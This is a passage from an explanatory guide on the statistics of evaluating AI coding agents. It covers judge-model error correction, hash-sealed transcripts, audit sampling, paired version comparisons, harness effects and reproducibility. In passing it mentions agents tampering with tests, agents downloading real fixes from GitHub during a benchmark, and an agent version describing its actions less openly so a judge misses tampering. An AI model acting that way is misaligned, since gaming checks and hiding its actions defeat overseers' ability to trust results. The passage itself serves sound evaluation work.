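Suppose the company updates its agent and the true rate of tampering stays at 5.3%. The new version tidies up test files more often, and the judge mistakes some of this for tampering, so its specificity falls from 0.96 to 0.93. The judge now flags 10.8% of runs. Using the old specificity, the company would calculate a true rate of 9.0% and report that tampering had increased by 70%.

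The error can also hide a real increase. If the true rate doubled to 10.5% but the new version described its actions less openly, the judge's sensitivity might fall from 0.80 to 0.40. The judge would then flag 7.8% of runs, slightly fewer than before, and the corrected rate would be 5.0%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from real data in which a judge model ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its raw labels put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Applying the same correction to both models increased Qwen's apparent lead to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3.

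The correction made the error larger because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This divisor is 0.76 in the coding example, so an error in the observed rate grows by about a third. It was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, where the judge was barely better than guessing.

Measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval far too wide to be useful. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's labels only to make the estimate more precise. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and most of its intervals excluded the true difference. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula.

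These were exam answers with a clear key, so the numbers won't carry over to agent transcripts. The problem could easily be as bad there, though, because agent versions can differ in how long their transcripts are and how much they explain. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, but evaluators often have only one set of human labels. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's accuracy on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers and applied it to 65,704 pairs, listing constant accuracy as an assumption.

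An evaluator who tests two agent versions needs human labels on transcripts from both. If the old version's transcripts are private, an outsider can't add those labels later.

### Sealing the records

Evaluators can use hashes to protect redacted or delayed transcripts from later edits. This also works for private transcripts, but the company has to publish a hash of each one when the evaluation ends.

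*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes open-source software that seals agent runs in this way. It combines the hashes of a run's files into a single value that changes if anyone edits or renames a file. It can also add a digital signature and a timestamp. But an exported bundle contains the key for checking its own signature, so a valid signature shows only that the contents are consistent. To know who signed it, the reader has to get the expected key from somewhere else. The timestamp is evidence of the date only if the reader trusts the service that issued it.

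A hash doesn't show that the record was complete or true when it was sealed. If part of NovaFabric's recorder fails, the recorder by default logs the error and lets the agent continue, so a sealed record can have gaps. A company could also run the evaluation three times and seal only the best attempt, or edit a transcript before sealing it.

This is harder to do if the company commits itself in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* used hashes to freeze the settings, prompts and analysis code before each of six stages, and disclosed 17 later amendments. The coding company could likewise publish its task list, the number of planned runs and a hash of its definition of tampering before starting. It could still run a secret trial first, but it couldn't change the definition after seeing the results.

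### What reading 60 transcripts can show

The company can also let an independent person read a random sample, under the kind of restricted access described earlier. The order of the steps matters:

1. The company publishes a hash and a label for every run.
2. The inspector draws run numbers at random, using a method that the company can't predict or influence.
3. The company shows the inspector those transcripts, and the inspector checks each hash.
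4. The inspector applies the published rule without looking at the published labels, then compares the two.
5. The inspector publishes the number of disagreements and counts any transcript that the company couldn't produce as an error.

If the company learned the numbers before publishing its labels, it could take special care over those runs.

Suppose the inspector reads 60 transcripts and finds no wrong labels. If a share e of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding none would be (1 − e)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when e is 4.9%. The inspector can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the labels are wrong. A single wrong label would raise that limit to 7.7%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300 transcripts with no wrong labels.

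An upper limit of 5% on a judge's error rate is weak assurance when the behaviour is rare. The coding company's judge mislabels only 4.8% of runs (19 false alarms and five missed cases in 500), yet almost half of its flags are wrong. Finding no errors in a sample of 60 runs doesn't quite rule out a judge like this. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, a judge that always answered "no" would have a 55% chance of making no errors in a sample that size.

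It's better to sample the flagged and unflagged runs separately. An inspector who reads all 40 flagged transcripts can count the false alarms instead of estimating them. Reading 150 of the other 460 would give an 86% chance of finding at least one of the five cases the judge missed.

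## How can an old result be tested on a newer agent version?

Suppose the company that announced a score of 310 out of 500 has retired that version of its coding agent, and the current version fixes 335 of the same 500 bugs. What we can infer about the old result from the new one depends on which claim we are testing.

Checking the claim "Version 1 fixed 310 of 500 bugs in March" requires version 1 itself or the records of its runs. A newer version's score cannot confirm or refute it.

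The claim that coding agents fix more bugs when they write a test first is about coding agents in general, so researchers can test it on a new version by running the same tasks with and without an instruction to write a test first. If the instruction doesn't help the new version, it may still have helped the old one.

New runs can cast doubt on an old score if they reveal a fault that the old evaluation shared. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early runs on SWE-bench Verified because agents with web access had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of the runs on DeepSeek and Qwen models. Anyone who has published a score from a similar setup has good reason to check it.

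Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that evaluators have to state what they are comparing before a score can support a claim. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same harness and environment, the comparison is between the models under that setup, whereas if each model has its own optimised harness, it is between complete agents. By that standard, 335 against 310 is a comparison of two complete agents, and it is fair only if the tasks, environment, grader and limits stayed the same.

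### From 310 to 335

If the company published only totals, an outsider has to treat the two scores as separate samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. A score of p on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the squared errors of two separate scores add up:

√(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.67 × 0.33/500) = 0.0302, or about 3.0 points

The 95% interval for the difference is 5 ± 1.96 × 3.02, or about −0.9 to 10.9 points. It includes zero, so the totals don't rule out that the two versions are equally good.

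Now suppose the company had published a pass or fail for each task. Of the 500 tasks, 45 changed from fail to pass, 20 changed from pass to fail, and 435 stayed the same. Each task then contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference:

- The average is (45 − 20)/500, or 0.05.
- The variance is (45 + 20)/500 − 0.05², or 0.1275.
- The standard error is √(0.1275/500) = 0.0160, or 1.6 points.

The paired interval is 5 ± 3.1 points, or about 1.9 to 8.1, which excludes zero. It is narrower than the unpaired interval because the two versions mostly pass and fail the same tasks. If their results were unrelated, about 230 tasks would have changed outcome instead of 65, and pairing would not have narrowed the interval.

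An outsider who has only totals can roughly estimate the paired interval. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. Here one score's standard error is 2.2 points, which gives an interval of 0.7 to 9.3 points. This interval is too wide if the two versions of the agent agree more often than Wang's typical pair, as they may.

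All these intervals assume that the tasks are independent. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage was three times as large after allowing for the grouping of questions by passage. Bugs from the same software project could have a similar effect.

The paired result is good evidence of a difference because 45 tasks were newly solved and only 20 newly failed. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 0.3% of the time. The total number of changed tasks is little evidence by itself. When Liu and Han reran unchanged agents on 45 hard tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed, the same share as 65 of 500. The paired result also doesn't identify the cause of the difference, which could be a better model, a longer time limit or a repaired test.

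### Running both versions before a shutdown

The best time to compare two versions is while both are still available. During the notice period before a shutdown, an evaluator can run both versions on the same tasks, with the same environment and grader, and mix the runs in random order so that any change in the environment affects both.

While both versions are available, the evaluator can also rerun the old one. If the standard deviation between sweeps is 1.5 points, five sweeps of each version give the difference between their mean scores a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2/5), or 0.95 points. If the old version has only its one published sweep, that standard deviation can't fall below 1.5 points, however many times the evaluator runs the new version.

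Suppose the old version averages 322 in its five new sweeps and the new version averages 335. The gap of 13 tasks, or 2.6 points, probably comes from the agent. The old version's rise from the published 310 to 322 must have another cause, such as a change in the environment or the endpoint, or bad luck in the published sweep. Chance could easily explain this rise of 12 tasks, or 2.4 points, since it is about 1.5 standard deviations. A reader who compared 335 with the published 310 would have credited the full 25-task gain to the new version.

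Repeating only one side of a comparison isn't enough, because the gap can change from run to run. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

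### Swapping the model and the harness separately

A side-by-side test still changes the model and the harness together. If the old and new parts are compatible, an evaluator can test all four combinations. In this invented example, each cell gives the bugs fixed out of 500 in one sweep:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 310 | 314 |
| New model | 325 | 335 |

The new model adds 15 fixes in the old harness and 21 in the new one, for an average of 18, or 3.6 points. The new harness adds an average of 7, or 1.4 points. Each average uses all four sweeps, so it has the same standard deviation as a single sweep, 1.5 points. The new model therefore probably helped, but the gain from the new harness could be chance.

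The new harness also added six more fixes for the new model than for the old one. This 1.2-point gap is far too small to interpret, because the difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of 3 points.

Liu and Han did this on a larger scale, with seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, no more than rerunning the same agent did, while swapping the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best across the models.

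Some combinations did differ. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. Two evaluators who each tested a different one of these models would have drawn opposite conclusions about OpenCode.

Liu and Han then looked for the cause of the Qwen result. When a reply hit its length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Hitting the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, and 33 of them failed. The researchers raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase fits the explanation but isn't statistically significant (p = 0.076). Changing one setting at a time can identify a cause much more precisely than swapping whole harnesses.

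In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) also changed only part of a harness. The revised version shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context window of only 20,480 tokens, the agent completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. The revised version included both changes, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

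Studies differ on how much the harness matters. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Holistic Agent Leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with a generalist harness.

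The choice of harnesses probably explains much of this disagreement. Liu and Han compared mature coding products, while the leaderboard compared a specialised coding harness with a general one. The adapter that connects a harness to the benchmark can also affect scores. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

A swap can also put a component at an unfair disadvantage. Liu and Han cite another study in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another. If the new model scores badly in the old harness, the two may simply be a poor match.

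### Keeping an old agent as a fixed reference

If the old agent has gone, an evaluator can't run it alongside the new one. But a different agent, built on an open-weight model and archived at the time of the original evaluation, can help show whether the test itself has changed:

1. During the original evaluation, run the reference agent several times on the same tasks. Save its final outputs, and archive its weights, harness release and settings.
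2. Later, grade the saved outputs again with the current grader. If the grader uses fixed rules, any new verdicts come from changes to the grader.
3. Run the archived agent again in the current environment, on the same type of hardware. Any further change comes from the environment or from chance.

Grading the saved outputs takes little compute and can reveal large changes. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts a model's final answer from its response. Accuracy for the same responses to a set of school maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

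Suppose the reference agent fixed 150 bugs in March and fixes 160 now. Subtracting its gain of 10 from the new version's gain of 25 leaves 15. This assumes that the changes to the test helped both agents equally, but a repair to a very hard task could help only the stronger one. A reference that solves almost nothing wouldn't benefit from such repairs, so it's better to choose one that performs about as well as the agent under test.

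Some of the material for a reference agent already exists. Ben Sghaier and colleagues archived all 35 releases of Qwen Code from their study of an open-weight model and the scripts to run them. But a reference agent can't detect a change in a hosted model, because it never contacts the provider.

### When two versions seem to perform the same

Suppose a third version fixes 312 bugs. It passes 34 tasks that the first version failed and fails 32 that the first version passed. Its score is 0.4 points higher, with a 95% interval of −2.8 to 3.6 for the difference. Because the interval includes a drop of almost three points, the company could report "no significant difference" but could not conclude that the versions perform equally well.

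A non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the test was too weak to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*). An equivalence test can tell these apart. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out both a drop and a gain larger than the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference is inside the margin.

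For the third version, the 90% interval is 0.4 ± 1.645 × 1.62, or about −2.3 to 3.1. The versions are equivalent within 5 points but not within 3. The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any two versions are equivalent if the margin is wide enough. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing it on the smallest effect worth caring about. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance.

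Narrow margins need many tasks. If the true difference is zero, the number is roughly:

n = (z_a + z_b)² f / m²

Here f is the share of tasks whose outcome changes, m is the margin and z_a is 1.645. For 80% power overall, z_b should be 1.28. Singh uses 0.84, which gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, but only a 60% chance that both succeed. With f = 0.13 and z_b = 1.28, a 5-point margin requires about 445 tasks and a 2-point margin about 2,780.

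Averaging over several models can narrow the interval. Liu and Han estimated an average difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models, with a 90% interval of −0.9 to 1.2, so the two are equivalent within 2 points on average. For individual models, the data supported equivalence only within 5 points.

Two versions with equal scores can still behave differently. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. An agent's results also vary between runs of the same version, so an evaluator has to compare the number of tasks whose outcomes change between versions with the number that change in a rerun. To test whether a new version deletes files more often, the evaluator needs a separate margin for that behaviour and a judge that is equally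 accurate on both versions.

### Reproduction attempts since 2024

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran several coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The agents included LATS, which searches through alternative solutions, and LDB, which debugs code written by another model or agent. The researchers ran each setup five times. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

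| Setup | Published | Average of five reruns | Range of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS, GPT-4 | 94.4 | 88.0 | 82.3–91.5 |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 78.7–83.5 |
| LDB, code from Reflexion | 95.1 | 88.9 | 86.6–91.5 |
| LDB, code from GPT-4 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 89.0–92.1 |
| LDB, code from GPT-3.5 | 82.9 | 80.2 | 78.7–82.9 |
| GPT-4 alone | 75.0 | 89.6 | 87.8–90.9 |

Three of the five published agent scores were higher than the best of their five reruns. If nothing had changed, a published score would beat all five reruns about one time in six, so a single case would be weak evidence of a change. But the LATS score with GPT-4 was 2.9 points above its best rerun. Kapoor and colleagues found that the LATS developers had run only some of the tests on certain problems, so wrong solutions could pass. The skipped tests accounted for about 3 points.

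The fourth row shows that a score can reproduce even when the claim built on it doesn't. LDB's published score of 89.6% was within the range of the reruns. The published score for GPT-4 alone was 75.0%, so debugging appeared to add 14.6 points, but in the reruns it added 1.4. If the two teams used different snapshots of GPT-4, that could explain part of the change in the baseline.

The researchers could trace these causes because they had the agents' code and, in one case, the original logs. STeP, a web-browsing agent, had tried to post on a copy of Reddit that limited how often users could post. Its log recorded the error message, but the grader still marked the task as a success. Kapoor and colleagues attribute many of the discrepancies more to the lack of standard evaluation methods than to mistakes by the agents' developers.

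These results date from 2024, and the field has since moved past the models and benchmark used. Angermeir and colleagues later had no more success in the software engineering study described above, where none of the five results they could test fully reproduced. They had already ruled out 51 of 69 papers that used OpenAI models because the materials were missing or seemed incomplete. For each study they could run, they repeated the experiment, calculated a 95% interval from the new results and checked whether the published figure fell inside it.

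### When more tasks stop helping

Evaluators often add tasks to get a firmer answer, but that helps only with some claims. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 13 harnesses and 54 models (counting the same model at different reasoning efforts as different models).

They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the differences the evaluator wants to measure. For ranking models on one benchmark, it is:

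R = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(th))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T and H measure how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task and from harness to harness. E is the remaining noise, and t and h are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. As t grows, the terms with T and E disappear, but H/h remains. If M and H are equal, reliability with one harness cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks are run. Four harnesses raise the limit to 0.8.

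The reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and harness, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. The researchers estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000.

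The estimates for harnesses are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For example, Hardy and colleagues estimate how well two harnesses would agree in ranking models on Online-Mind2Web at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The general point follows from the formula and doesn't depend on these figures.

Adding more models isn't one of the study's remedies, because models are what it ranks. A claim about an instruction or a harness is different, since the evaluator wants to know whether it holds across models. For the coding company, the choice looks like this:

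| Claim | What to add |
|---|---|
| The new version fixes more bugs of this kind than the old one | Tasks and repeated runs |
| The new model is better than the old model at fixing these bugs | Harnesses |
| The new model is better at agent tasks in general | Benchmarks and harnesses |
| Writing a test first helps coding agents | Models and harnesses |

Testing the last claim requires more than one new agent, because an instruction might help one model and hurt another, as OpenCode did in Liu and Han's comparison.
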